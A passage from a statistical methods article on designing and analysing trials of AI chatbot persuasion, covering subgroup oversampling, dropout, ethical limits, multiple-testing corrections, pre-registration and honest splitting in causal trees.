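| 50% | 3.0 | 2.0 |

Raising the group's share of the sample from 5 to 20 per cent brings most of the gain from oversampling. The greater expense is screening, since researchers would have to screen about 8,000 members of the public to find 400 from the group, and 20,000 to find 1,000. They also need to choose the group before recruitment begins, because oversampling people who live alone won't help an analyst who later suspects that people who sleep badly are the vulnerable users.

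### Measuring and assigning people

Errors in recording who belongs to a group can undo the benefit of a large sample. Suppose that 5 per cent of participants are heavy users of companion chatbots, and that persuasion moves them 10 points more than other people. A screening question correctly identifies 80 per cent of them, but 5 per cent of everyone else also answers yes. Fewer than half of the people who answer yes are then heavy users, and the difference between people who answer yes and people who answer no is only about 4.5 points. A trial of 2,000 people could have detected the 10-point difference if it had identified heavy users correctly, but the smallest difference it can detect between those who answer yes and those who answer no is 5.3 points, which is more than 4.5.

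False positives, people wrongly counted as members of a group, distort results most when the group is rare, and online surveys attract some of them. *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025) mentions respondents who speed through for the money or give phony answers to troll researchers. Asking about the same characteristic in two different ways, ideally in an earlier survey, helps remove these respondents. For traits measured on a scale, such as loneliness, the required sample size is inversely proportional to the measure's reliability, which is the share of its variance that reflects real differences between people. A scale with a reliability of 0.6 needs two thirds more participants than a perfectly reliable one. Longer questionnaires are more reliable, but more people give up on them.

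Adjusting for the first rating is usually the easiest way to gain precision. It multiplies the variance by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between first and final ratings, so a correlation of 0.88 cuts the necessary sample by more than three quarters. However, people who have just stated an opinion may try to stay consistent with it. An early comparison of six experiments, *Increasing Precision in Survey Experiments Without Introducing Bias*, found little or no such bias. Jordan and colleagues then ran six experiments in each of three samples, with 13,163 people in total, and found smaller effects in 16 of 18 comparisons when they asked for the outcome twice. They still recommend the design in most cases, because the gain in precision usually outweighs a small bias. The desire to be consistent may also be stronger in some groups than in others, which could bias comparisons between subgroups.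 Researchers can check for this by randomly leaving out the first rating for some participants, but they will need a large sample to detect a difference.

Stratified randomisation sorts people into groups, then assigns half of each group to each arm. It matters most when the groups are very small. Assigning ten people by coin toss produces a split of 8 to 2 or worse about one time in nine, but with 100 people the split is rarely uneven enough to matter. *Balancing precision and retention in experimental design* points out that the precision promised by stratification and first ratings assumes that they do not reduce the sample. If the extra questions drive away people who are tired or distressed, the trial may lose the participants it most needs.

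### Several conversations per person

Researchers can also collect more data from each participant. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* (Sommet et al., 2023) reports that, in simulations, testing each person in more than one condition increased the power to detect interactions by 75 per cent without adding participants. Having four conversations with each person instead of one would at best halve the standard error of a group's effect. However, 400 conversations with 100 teenagers would only describe those teenagers more precisely, not make them more typical of teenagers in general.

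The expert-persuader study is the largest example, with 18,978 conversations from 6,923 people. Its first three experiments, on attitudes, include 16,088 conversations with 4,055 people, or about four each. Participants could return for more sessions, each on a different policy within an experiment. At each session, the platform randomly assigned them to an AI persuader, a human persuader or a neutral chat with an AI. The fourth experiment, on donations, allowed only one session.

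Such data seem well suited to finding people who are easy to persuade time after time. A model for that purpose, simplified to two conditions, would be

Y_ij = α + βW_ij + a_i + b_iW_ij + ε_ij

Here Y_ij is the final rating of person *i* in conversation *j*, adjusted for the first rating, and W_ij is 1 if the conversation was persuasive. The term a_i is a person's tendency to give higher or lower final ratings in any condition, and b_i is their stable susceptibility, meaning how much more or less persuasion moves them than the average β. Hackenburg and colleagues included a_i in their main model but not b_i. This is a reasonable way to estimate averages from people who took part several times, but it assigns everyone the same susceptibility. The model also adjusts for how many conversations a person had already had, so ratings can drift over time, but the effect of persuasion cannot grow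 or shrink with experience.

Adding b_i would not identify the susceptible individuals. Someone with two persuasive and two neutral conversations has a personal effect with a standard error of

√(σ²/2 + σ²/2) = σ

or 12 points, which is more than most average effects. Bringing it down to 3 points would take 64 conversations. Mixed models deal with such noise by pulling each person's estimate towards the average, and as Bi and colleagues explain, they pull harder when a person's history is short. If true susceptibility had a standard deviation of 5 points, the share of the deviation to keep would be

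5²/(5² + 12²) ≈ 0.15

A person who appeared to be 30 points more persuadable than average would then get an estimate of 4 or 5 points above average.

The expert-persuader study has even less information per person. In its first two experiments, only about one conversation in nine was neutral, so many participants never had one. For those participants, an analyst cannot tell whether they are easily persuaded or drift towards agreement in any survey.

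The data are more useful for estimating how much susceptibility varies across the whole population, because that estimate can draw on thousands of people. But each person discussed a different policy in each session. Someone may be easy to persuade about a policy they have never heard of and impossible to persuade about immigration, and four conversations are too few to separate general susceptibility from reactions to particular policies. Repeating the same policy would not solve this, because some of the persuasion lasts. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again after five to ten months, 1.9 points of AI's initial 12.9-point effect remained.

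To test whether some people are consistently more susceptible to persuasion, a trial would give everyone an equal number of persuasive and neutral conversations, on policies in random order, over several months. Analysts would rank people by their response in the early conversations, then estimate the effect of persuasion in the later ones. If susceptibility is stable, the people who ranked highest should again change their views more than others, relative to their own neutral conversations.

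### Who takes part and who drops out

None of these methods shows how people who never enter the trial would respond. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited adults fluent in English through Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys, and opened the experiments during set four-hour windows each day. They warn that people who would not choose to have such conversations with AI may respond differently. Members of these panels are also unusually practised at taking surveys. The median Prolific participant in the survey by Jordan and colleagues completed 30 surveys a month, compared with 2 in a panel recruited by random sampling.

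Adult panels exclude children. People in a crisis are unlikely to take surveys, and those who do may fail the attention checks that researchers use to remove careless respondents. Panels may include few heavy users of companion chatbots, since even in Fang and colleagues' month-long ChatGPT trial, most participants had never used one. A single conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot may also reveal little about heavy users. In *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on the AI Security Institute's trials, Gausen argues that influence varies between users and accumulates over repeated exposure.

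To reach these groups, researchers need to recruit through schools, clinics or the companion apps. People from different sources will differ in many ways, so researchers should randomise within each source and use the same chatbot and questions throughout. A larger effect among clinic patients would then be real for that sample, though it might be due to their age or habits rather than their illness.

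Dropout can hide an effect even after successful recruitment. If a persuasive chatbot moves 40 vulnerable people by 5 points and another ten by 30, the average effect in the group is 10 points. But if those ten find the conversation upsetting and leave before the final question, the measured effect is only 5. In a trial with 1,000 people in that arm, their leaving would raise the overall dropout rate by just one percentage point, which would probably go unnoticed.

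In the expert-persuader study, between 3.5 and 5.0 per cent of participants in each experiment entered a conversation but gave no final answer. Dropout differed between conditions in two of the four experiments, so Hackenburg and colleagues calculated Lee bounds. This method trims the arm with less dropout until both arms have lost the same share, once by removing its highest answers and once by removing its lowest. AI kept its advantage over human persuaders in both cases, but this check covers only the average effect, not the effects within subgroups. If ratings are roughly normal with a standard deviation of 12, a gap in dropout of one percentage point can shift an estimate by about 0.3 points in either direction, while the 20-percentage-point gap among the 50 vulnerable people could shift theirs by about 4. Researchers should report dropout by arm within each group of concern, and offer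 people who drop out a single outcome question instead of the full survey.

### Ethical limits and substitutes

The people whose vulnerability matters most are often the ones researchers can least justify exposing to persuasion. A healthy adult can reasonably agree to hear a one-sided case about planning law, but randomly assigning suicidal people to a chatbot that argues against treatment would be indefensible, however much evaluators might learn.

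Getting informed consent is difficult because telling participants that a chatbot will try to persuade them is itself a safeguard, like the fuller disclosure in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's trial. Researchers therefore often withhold some information until the end. Participants in the expert-persuader study gave informed consent but did not learn whether their partner was a human or an AI. Withholding such information is easier to justify when participants are well and the topic is mild.

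Field experiments reach people in their ordinary surroundings, but they can make consent and screening impossible. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) reports a large experiment on AI persuasion among Reddit users. The experiment led to a dispute over consent because the researchers had not told users that they were taking part. Researchers who do not ask people to participate also cannot screen out those who are in distress.

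One substitute is to study milder outcomes by having a chatbot argue about a minor policy or ask for part of a £1 bonus, as in the donation experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues. Such a trial can include people whom a riskier one would have to exclude, but someone who gives away 60 pence more after a conversation might still resist advice to stop taking medication. Another option is to recruit people who already use a chatbot and randomise only a safeguard. Nobody then receives more persuasion than they would have otherwise, although the trial can't show how much the chatbot was influencing them before. Tests with invented user profiles expose no one to persuasion, but they don't measure how real people respond.

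Stopping rules limit harm during a trial, but rules based on average ratings work poorly for small groups. Halfway through a trial with 100 members of the group, the estimated effect has a standard error of 3.4 points, so a threshold low enough to catch harm would often halt a safe trial by chance. Signs of distress in individual conversations are a better trigger, and someone independent of the research team should decide whether to continue. When researchers end a participant's conversation early, they should still ask for a final rating where that is safe, or the rule itself will cause selective dropout.

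Debriefing tells participants what the chatbot was meant to do and corrects anything false it told them. Researchers should measure beliefs again afterwards, since a correction may not remove the whole effect, and contact vulnerable participants later. Debriefing conflicts with measuring how long persuasion lasts, because any later follow-up measures the combined effect of the persuasion and the debriefing. For vulnerable groups, debriefing should come first, even if researchers learn less about persistence.

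Records of which people changed their views, and after which messages, could help someone target similar people. Hackenburg and colleagues published the data behind their results but released only 24 example transcripts, partly because transcripts labelled with their persuasive effect could be used to train more persuasive models. A trial that also recorded loneliness or mental illness would need tighter limits on access, which would make it harder for outsiders to check its subgroup findings.

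## Registering subgroup tests and correcting for their number

A persuasion trial that records 20 characteristics of its participants gives an analyst 20 chances to find a moderator, and some characteristics may pass the test by luck. When a characteristic makes no difference to the effect (a true null), a test at the usual threshold still gives a significant result 5 per cent of the time. If all 20 characteristics are true nulls and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false finding is

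1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

If no real differences exist, ten independent tests at the 5 per cent level have a 40 per cent chance of producing at least one false positive. Combining user characteristics produces many more tests. Bornkamp, Lu and Bretz (2026), in *Assessment of evidence against homogeneity in exhaustive subgroup treatment effect plots*, used simulated data that mimic a heart-disease trial with 19 baseline variables. Taking the variables singly and in pairs gave 1,408 subgroups with at least 50 patients in each arm. If the treatment had affected everyone equally, about 70 of those subgroups would still have differed significantly from the overall effect by chance at the 5 per cent level.

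Many of these subgroups overlap, so false findings tend to come in clusters. Women over 60 and retired women are largely the same people, and a chance result in one group will probably reappear in the other. Effects in the same direction across five similar subgroups may therefore provide little more evidence than an effect in one.

Readers can correct only for tests they know about. A p-value of 0.01 is fairly strong evidence if the researchers ran one test, but if they ran 20, chance alone would produce at least one value that low 18 per cent of the time. The main purpose of registering subgroup tests is to show readers how many were run.

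### Significant in one group but not in the other

A treatment that affects two groups equally can produce a significant result in only one of them, yet researchers often take this pattern as evidence that the groups respond differently. Suppose a chatbot moves everyone by 3 points in the earlier trial of 2,000 people with a 5 per cent subgroup. The standard error is about 0.55 among the 1,900 and 2.4 among the 100, so the effect is 5.4 standard errors in the large group and 1.25 in the small one. The result would typically be significant only in the large group.

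Equal group sizes don't solve the problem. If two groups have the same true effect and each test has 80 per cent power, exactly one of the tests will be significant in 32 per cent of trials. With 50 per cent power, this happens in half of trials.

The American election experiment by Lin and colleagues is easy to misread in this way, because starting likelihood of voting significantly moderated the chatbots' effect only among Trump supporters. For each standard deviation increase in starting likelihood, the effect on the likelihood of voting fell by 2.58 points among Trump supporters (p = 0.025) and by 1.76 points among Harris supporters (p = 0.095). Showing that the two groups respond differently requires testing the difference between these figures, which is 0.82 points with a standard error of 1.56 (p of about 0.60). The data therefore provide no real evidence that the pattern was stronger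 among Trump supporters.

### Why the largest estimate is exaggerated

Suppose researchers divide 2,000 people into ten equal groups, and the chatbot moves every group by exactly 3 points. Each group's estimate has a standard error of 1.7. On average, the largest of the ten estimates is 1.54 standard errors above the true effect, and the smallest is equally far below it. The "most affected" group would therefore appear to move by 5.6 points and the "least affected" by 0.4. The bias comes from using the estimates to pick the groups, as with the threshold rule that Athey and Imbens analysed.

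A multilevel model reduces this exaggeration by pulling each group's estimate towards the average, as the earlier mixed model did for individual users. If the groups' true effects follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ, the model gives:

shrunken effect = μ + [τ² / (τ² + SE²)] × (estimate − μ)

If the true effects have a standard deviation of 1 point, the fraction in brackets is 0.26. The largest of the ten raw estimates would then average 6.0 points, and the model would shrink it to 3.8. The true effect in the group with the largest estimate would also average 3.8 points, so shrinkage removes the exaggeration when the model's assumptions hold.

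In practice, the analyst has to estimate τ from how much more the group estimates vary than sampling error would explain, and ten groups provide little information about this. In roughly a third of such trials, the simplest estimate of τ would be zero, and the model would assign every group the same effect.

Shrinkage is also strongest in the smallest groups, where it can hide real harm. A group of 50 people has a standard error of 3.4 points, so the model keeps only 8 per cent of its deviation from the mean. If the chatbot's true effect on those people were 12 points, the shrunken estimate would average 3.7. Bi and colleagues note that the assumed distribution affects how much estimates shrink. Under a normal distribution with a small τ, a group at 12 points is almost impossible. Researchers who have a particular vulnerable group in mind should therefore give it a separate term in the model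 and publish its raw estimate and interval alongside any shrunken one.

### Three corrections applied to one list

Suppose a trial tests ten moderators of a chatbot's effect and gets the p-values below. The other columns show the threshold each value must meet under three common corrections.

| Moderator | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI | 0.001 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
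| First rating | 0.0054 | 0.0050 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| Knowledge of the issue | 0.016 | 0.0050 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| Age | 0.018 | 0.0050 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| Loneliness | 0.034 | 0.0050 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| Education | 0.060 | 0.0050 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |
| Interest in politics | 0.150 | 0.0050 | 0.0125 | 0.035 |
| Party | 0.320 | 0.0050 | 0.0167 | 0.040 |
| Gender | 0.550 | 0.0050 | 0.0250 | 0.045 |
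| Income | 0.810 | 0.0050 | 0.0500 | 0.050 |

Without correction, five moderators have p-values below 0.05. Bonferroni's method divides 0.05 by the number of tests, here ten, and only trust in AI meets the resulting threshold of 0.005. The method limits the family-wise error rate, which is the chance of making at least one false finding. Each test of a true null hypothesis has a 0.5 per cent chance of meeting that threshold, so the chance that any of the ten tests produces a false finding is at most 5 per cent.

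Holm's method gives the same guarantee but can produce more findings. The analyst starts with the smallest p-value and compares each one in turn with 0.05 divided by the number of tests that remain (ten, then nine, then eight), stopping at the first failure. The test for first rating passes at 0.0056 and the test for knowledge fails at 0.0063, so there are two findings. To see why the guarantee holds, suppose that six of the ten nulls are true. When the analyst reaches the first of these, at least six tests remain, so the threshold is at most 0.05/6. The chance that any of the six true nulls has a p-value that low is at most 5 per cent.

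The Benjamini-Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among all findings. Each test's threshold is 0.05 times its rank, divided by the number of tests. The analyst finds the lowest row in the table that meets its threshold and accepts that row and every row above it. Here that row is age, in fourth place, so there are four findings, including knowledge, even though its p-value of 0.016 is above its own threshold of 0.015. Ten true nulls would produce an average of 0.2 p-values below age's threshold of 0.020, and 0.2 is 5 per cent of four findings.

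The Bonferroni and Holm guarantees hold however the tests are related, but the Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee requires the tests to be independent or positively dependent in a particular way.

Many papers report adjusted p-values, which readers can compare directly with 0.05. For first rating, the adjusted value is 10 × 0.0054 = 0.054 under Bonferroni and 9 × 0.0054 = 0.049 under Holm.

### Choosing a correction

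Researchers who want to confirm that one named group is vulnerable should register one interaction and test it at 5 per cent without a correction. If they name several groups and each result could lead to a separate policy, such as a compulsory warning for teenagers, Holm's method is the better choice, because even one false finding would be harmful. Any result that is significant under Bonferroni's method is also significant under Holm's. Bonferroni's is still useful for planning, since its threshold doesn't depend on the results.

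Correcting for multiple tests increases the required sample less than many researchers fear. With Bonferroni's threshold for ten tests, a trial needs about 70 per cent more people than with one test to keep 80 per cent power for each. With 1,408 tests, it needs about 3.2 times as many as with one. Studying a group that makes up 10 per cent of the sample rather than half multiplies the required sample by 2.8, even for a single test.

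Benjamini-Hochberg is usually the better choice for screening a long list of subgroups. A false finding at this stage leads to one unnecessary follow-up test, whereas requiring near certainty for every subgroup would discard most of those worth following up.

When subgroups overlap heavily, the Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary because it doesn't account for the overlap. Bornkamp and colleagues instead first calculate a value for each patient that combines the observed outcome with predicted outcomes under both treatments. The average of these values within a subgroup estimates its treatment effect. The analyst then measures how many standard errors each subgroup's effect lies from the overall effect and records the largest distance.

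To see how large that distance would be by chance, the analyst randomly flips the sign of each patient's deviation from the overall effect, recalculates every subgroup's distance, and records the largest. The analyst repeats this many times. A subgroup's p-value is the share of repetitions in which the largest distance is at least as great as that subgroup's observed distance. Within each repetition, a patient's deviation has the same sign in every subgroup they belong to, so the comparison accounts for overlap between subgroups.

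### Why a q-value can be smaller than its p-value

The Benjamini-Hochberg calculation treats every test as a possible true null. Storey and Tibshirani (2003), in *Statistical significance for genomewide studies*, proposed a less cautious approach for genetic research, where one study may test thousands of features and expect many real effects. Their q-value is the smallest false discovery rate at which a given test would count as a finding. For a p-value p among m tests, it is

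q = π₀ × m × p / (number of p-values no larger than p)

where π₀ is the estimated share of true nulls. If a test further down the list has a lower q-value, the analyst uses that one instead.

π₀ can be estimated because true nulls produce p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, while real effects produce mostly small ones. Values above 0.5 therefore come mainly from true nulls, and doubling their number gives a rough count of all the nulls. In the list of ten moderators, two p-values exceed 0.5, which suggests that four of the ten are true nulls and π₀ is 0.4. The Benjamini-Hochberg adjusted p-value for education is 0.10, so its q-value is 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.04. Education now counts as a finding at the 5 per cent level, although its uncorrected p-value of 0.06 was not significant.

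Whether education counts as a moderator here depends on an unrelated test of party. If the p-value for party had been 0.52 instead of 0.32, the estimate of π₀ would have been 0.6 and the q-value for education would have been 0.06. Jiang and Doerge (2008) stress in *Estimating the Proportion of True Null Hypotheses for Multiple Comparisons* that the estimate of π₀ needs both small bias and small variance, which is hard to achieve with few tests.

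In *Q-values way smaller than P-values! Is that kosher?*, Banta (2014) asked a mailing list for users of genetics software about a small set of tests in which a p-value of 0.79 had a q-value of 0.040. The statistician Gordon Smyth replied that such q-values were not statistically defensible, mainly because of the estimate of π₀. He uses Benjamini-Hochberg for any number of tests.

According to the published *Peer Review File* for Lin and colleagues' study of AI persuasion, a referee objected that the researchers had fitted more than 40 outcome models without correcting for multiple tests. The researchers added q-values and explained that some could be smaller than the matching p-values. They also removed a sentence about a difference between supporters and opponents of legalising psychedelics, because the difference had a p-value below 0.05 but a q-value above 0.05.

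Similar p-values received very different q-values in the three countries:

| Experiment | p-value | q-value | Share of true nulls implied by the largest p-values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 0.322 | 0.071 | about 16% |
| United States | 0.322 | 0.204 | about 46% |
| Canada | 0.317 | 0.564 | about 100% |

The last column follows from the formula because, for the largest p-value in a family, the count in the denominator equals m, so q is π₀ × p. According to the documentation for *qvalue*, the standard software, no q-value can exceed π₀.

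When most tests in a family concern real effects, a weak result can have a low q-value. Imagine 100 tests, of which 84 concern real effects with tiny p-values and 16 are true nulls. About five of the nulls will have p-values below 0.322, so accepting every result up to that threshold gives 89 findings, of which nearly 6 per cent are false. That rate is accurate for the whole batch, but the false findings are all among the larger p-values, and a test at 0.322 is almost certainly one of them. The overview *MultipleTesting.com* describes the local false discovery rate as the probability that a particular null is true, which would be close to 100 per cent for that test.

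The Polish p-value of 0.322 is for the pro-Nawrocki chatbot's effect on how likely Nawrocki's own supporters were to vote, estimated at −2.04 points. Lin and colleagues describe the effect as not significant, but a reader who accepted a false discovery rate of 10 per cent would conclude from the q-value that the chatbot had made those supporters less likely to vote.

Which tests are in the family matters as much as the correction formula. The two Polish models of voting likelihood contain 28 tests with q-values, and these appear to share one family. Some tests concern the chatbot's main effect, some concern moderators, and some compare the instructions given to the chatbot. Others concern only whether people's first answers predicted their final ones equally well under different instructions, which is not a question about the treatment effect.

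Six of the 28 p-values exceed 0.5, so the simple estimate of π₀ is 43 per cent, which would turn 0.322 into a q-value of about 0.20. Applying Benjamini-Hochberg to the same 28 tests would leave no findings, since the smallest adjusted p-value is 0.15. But if the family contained only the chatbots' two main effects, the pro-Trzaskowski chatbot's effect on Trzaskowski's own supporters (p = 0.012) would remain significant, with an adjusted value of 0.024.

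Mixing main effects with moderators can also create findings under Benjamini-Hochberg. Suppose the researchers add ten main effects, all with p-values below 0.001, to the list of ten moderators. Loneliness moves from fifth place among ten to fifteenth among 20, so its threshold rises from 0.025 to 0.0375 and its p-value of 0.034 passes, even though the evidence about loneliness hasn't changed. If all ten moderators were true nulls, 0.375 of them would pass that threshold on average, which is a small share of 15 findings but a larger share of the five that concern moderators. Most readers already expect a persuasive chatbot to persuade, so researchers should correct moderators as a separate family, or at least say that they combined the two.

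### What a registration must fix

A registration that says only "we will explore moderators" leaves the number of tests open. The following entries would suit an invented trial of a warning placed above a persuasive chatbot:

| Decision | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Moderators and expected direction | Trust in AI, age and loneliness; less protection expected for people with higher trust |
| Coding and cut points | Trust is the mean of three items from 0 to 100, analysed as a continuous variable |
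| Model | Final rating predicted by warning, moderator, their product and first rating |
| Family and correction | Three interactions, Holm at 5 per cent; main effect tested separately |
| Smallest difference that matters | 3 points between people at the 25th and 75th percentiles of trust |
| Exclusions | People who fail an attention check before random assignment |
| Machine search | Causal forest with 2,000 trees; all tuning settings listed; random half of participants used for the search; seed 4127 |

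Cut points need to be set in advance because an analyst could otherwise compare people above and below the ages of 30, 40, 50 and 60 and report only the strongest result. For a characteristic that makes no difference, that could raise the chance of a false finding from 5 to as much as 19 per cent. Registering the expected direction matters because almost any interaction can seem sensible afterwards. For example, an analyst could say lonely users were easier to persuade because they needed company, or harder to persuade because they were wary of strangers.

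Small changes in exclusions can change whether a subgroup result is significant. When Lin and colleagues repeated their American analysis without people who had failed an attention check, the number of Harris supporters fell from 1,259 to 1,224, and the p-value for the moderating effect of starting likelihood fell from 0.095 to 0.049. They had registered this as a robustness check and reported both versions. A team without a registration could have reported only the significant one.

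Readers can interpret a null result more easily if the researchers stated in advance the smallest difference that matters. If that difference is 3 points, an interval from −1 to 2 rules out an important difference in either direction, while an interval from −5 to 7 doesn't.

### Planning a machine search

Machine learning lets researchers search hundreds of combinations of characteristics, including ones they wouldn't have thought to specify. Researchers can register the search procedure, including its random seed, even though they don't know which subgroups it will find. The seed matters because a causal forest (an average of many randomly grown trees) can rank people differently each time it runs, and choosing the most striking run is another hidden form of multiple testing. Researchers can also register how they will split the participants, keeping some out of the search so that they can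 be used to estimate effects in the groups it finds.

Chen and colleagues describe WATCH, a workflow for this kind of exploration in drug development. The research team first lists the candidate moderators and the outside evidence for each, ideally before anyone can access the trial's final data. It then prepares the data, explores differences in effect, and discusses the results with experts from several disciplines. The team treats moderators with no prior evidence as more speculative, and avoids implying that it has confirmed an effect in a subgroup.

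The exploration starts with a global test of whether the effect varies with any of the candidate moderators. An analyst compares a model that has no interactions with one that has an interaction for every candidate, and checks whether the second fits better by more than chance would explain. Chen and colleagues note that the usual approximation for this test can be poor even with a moderate number of variables. The analyst can instead simulate many datasets from the model without interactions, fit both models to each, and see how often the improvement is as large as in the real data. If the global test gives little evidence that effects vary, any ranking of moderators that follows is probably mostly noise. The test covers all candidates at once, so it needs no further correction, but a strong effect in one small group may be too diluted for it to detect.

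Lin and colleagues fitted exploratory causal forests in Canada and Poland, and labelled them as post hoc after a referee asked for clearer labels. They list the characteristics they used (19 in Canada and 18 in Poland) and their rule for choosing which to plot, and they estimated the effects on data that the forest had not been trained on. Another team could make this a planned analysis by registering the same procedure before a new trial.

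### The record of subgroup claims in medicine

Medical researchers have tested subgroups for decades, and their record is poor. *Evaluation of Evidence of Statistical Support and Corroboration of Subgroup Claims in Randomized Clinical Trials* (Wallach and colleagues, 2017) examined 117 subgroup claims from the abstracts of 64 trials. Only 46 of the claims (39 per cent) had support from a significant interaction test. Of those 46, researchers had planned 13 in advance and corrected one for multiple testing. Researchers later tried to corroborate five of the 46 in other trials or meta-analyses, and none of these attempts found a significant subgroup effect.

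The lack of follow-up is as striking as the failures. Zero successes in five attempts is discouraging, but it is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 45 per cent, and some follow-up studies may have been too small to detect a real difference.

Even honest researchers would produce many false claims by testing unlikely moderators in small trials. Suppose that one in ten of the moderators they test is real, and that their trials have 10 per cent power to detect an interaction, as the sixteen-times rule implies for a typical trial. Out of 1,000 tests at the 5 per cent significance level, ten of the 100 real moderators would be significant, along with 45 of the 900 true nulls. Only 18 per cent of the significant findings would be real. If half of the moderators were real and power were 80 per cent, 94 per cent of the significant findings would be real. Choosing moderators with good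 prior evidence and recruiting enough people can therefore improve reliability more than any correction.

Yusuf and colleagues argued in *Analysis and Interpretation of Treatment Effects in Subgroups of Patients in Randomized Clinical Trials* (1991) that a trial's overall result is usually a better guide to the effect in a subgroup than the subgroup's own estimate. They expected treatment effects to differ in size between patients but rarely in direction. ISIS-2, a 1988 trial of aspirin after suspected heart attacks, showed how subgroup estimates can mislead. Aspirin clearly saved lives overall, but when the investigators divided the patients by star sign, it appeared slightly harmful to those born under Gemini or Libra.

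This record may not carry over fully to AI persuasion. People probably differ more in their politics than in how their blood responds to aspirin, and it is easy to imagine a chatbot pushing someone away from the view it argues for. Persuasion researchers can also often repeat an online trial within weeks, while a new heart-attack trial may take years.

### Discovery and missed harm

Researchers who register their subgroup tests can still look for vulnerable groups they hadn't thought of in advance. Registration only separates planned results from exploratory ones, and the plan can include a machine search for unexpected groups. In the trials of political action, for example, the comparison of supporters with sceptics was unplanned, and the researchers could still publish it as exploratory. Some researchers worry that registration prevents discovery. That worry is more justified where journals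 and funders undervalue exploratory work, because researchers may then register long lists of moderators just in case, or not look beyond the ones they registered.

Strict correction may, however, miss real harm to small groups. In the trial of 2,000 people, a difference of 6.9 points between a 5 per cent subgroup and everyone else has an 80 per cent chance of being significant in a single test. Bonferroni's correction for ten tests lowers that chance to 50 per cent. For a difference of 3 points, the chance falls from about 23 to 6 per cent. The main problem in that case is the sample size, since even a single uncorrected test would usually miss the difference.

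A result that is not significant after correction is also easy to mistake for evidence of no effect. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested whether labelling sponsored books and warning shoppers about them would make a chatbot's sales pitch less effective. This comparison was one of the study's registered predictions. The share of shoppers who chose a sponsored book fell from 61.2 to 55.5 per cent, with an adjusted p-value of 0.47. The published standard errors imply an unadjusted p-value of about 0.10 and a confidence interval from a 12-point reduction to a 1-point increase. Neither p-value is significant, but the adjusted value makes the evidence for an effect look much weaker than it was.

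Salvi and colleagues also found no significant differences between the five AI models they used, after correcting for the false discovery rate. With only about 80 people per model in each condition, they could easily have missed a gap of less than roughly 20 percentage points even without the correction.

Researchers can improve their chance of detecting harm to small groups while still limiting false positives. They can register the groups of greatest concern as a separate family, so that tests of income or education don't make it harder to detect harm to teenagers. They can also divide the 5 per cent significance level unequally, for example by testing one vulnerable group at 4 per cent and sharing the remaining 1 per cent among all the other tests. They should publish the estimate and confidence interval for every group they named, whatever its p-value, because an interval that includes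 serious harm is a reason to collect more data.

Researchers can also set a lower threshold for investigating a possible harm than for announcing one. If they accept a false discovery rate of 20 per cent on the list of ten moderators, Benjamini-Hochberg selects six for follow-up instead of four, adding loneliness and education. On average, about one of the six would be a false lead. A second trial of those six could identify it, and running that trial would be a much smaller burden than overlooking a group that the chatbot harms.

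## Searching for subgroups with honest splitting

Suppose an analyst has a trial of 1,000 users, half of whom talked to a persuasive chatbot. The data include 20 yes/no traits, each shared by half of the users, and none of them makes any difference to the effect. With a standard deviation of 12 points after adjusting for the first rating, the difference in effect between people with a trait and people without it has a standard error of

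2 × 12/√(1,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 1.5

The analyst calculates all 20 differences and picks the largest in either direction. If the traits are independent, that difference averages 2.2 standard errors, or about 3.3 points. If the analyst then measured the same trait in 1,000 new users, the expected difference would be zero.

Recruiting new users is expensive, so honest splitting divides the existing ones into two halves. The analyst uses 500 users to pick the trait and the other 500 to estimate its difference. The largest difference in the first half is even more exaggerated, at about 4.7 points, but the analyst doesn't report it. The estimate from the second half averages zero, with a standard error of 2.1.

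The corrections for multiple tests described above require stronger evidence for a finding but leave the estimated effect exaggerated. Honest splitting removes the exaggeration no matter how many combinations of traits the analyst tried, even if nobody could count them.

### Growing a causal tree

The causal tree of Athey and Imbens automates the search. A tree sorts people with a series of questions, such as whether their trust in AI is above 60, and the groups at the end are its leaves. The analyst proceeds in four steps:

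1. Randomly divide the participants into a training sample and an estimation sample, usually of equal size.
2. In the training sample, try every split on every trait, keep the one that most improves a score, and repeat within each new group.
3. Prune the tree by removing splits that do not improve the score in data left out of the growing.
4. Sort the estimation sample into the leaves. In each leaf, subtract the control mean from the chatbot mean and calculate an ordinary confidence interval.

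Athey and Imbens give the score for two samples of equal size. *Significance-First Splitting* (2026) prints the general form:

(1/N_tr) Σ_i τ̂(X_i)² − (1/N_tr + 1/N_est) Σ_ℓ [S₁²(ℓ)/p + S₀²(ℓ)/(1 − p)]

N_tr and N_est are the sizes of the training and estimation samples, and p is the share of users assigned to the chatbot. τ̂(X_i) is the estimated effect in the leaf that contains training user *i*. S₁²(ℓ) and S₀²(ℓ) are the variances of the ratings in the chatbot and control arms within leaf ℓ.

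The first term, the mean of the squared effects, equals the square of the mean effect plus the variance of the effects. A split hardly changes the mean effect, so the first term rises mainly when the new leaves have different effects.

The second term penalises noise. The square of a noisy estimate is too large on average by exactly the estimate's variance, and the 1/N_tr part removes this excess from the first term. The 1/N_est part accounts for the noise the leaf effects will have when the analyst recalculates them in the estimation sample. Leaf size cancels out of the penalty because a smaller leaf has a noisier estimate but contains proportionally fewer people.

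With a standard deviation of 12 and equal arms, each leaf adds 144/0.5 + 144/0.5 = 576 to the sum. If both samples have 1,000 users, each extra leaf subtracts 576 × 2/1,000 = 1.15 from the score. A split then improves the score whenever the difference between its two groups exceeds √2 (about 1.4) standard errors. This threshold is so low that, with 20 irrelevant traits, at least one would exceed it 97 per cent of the time.

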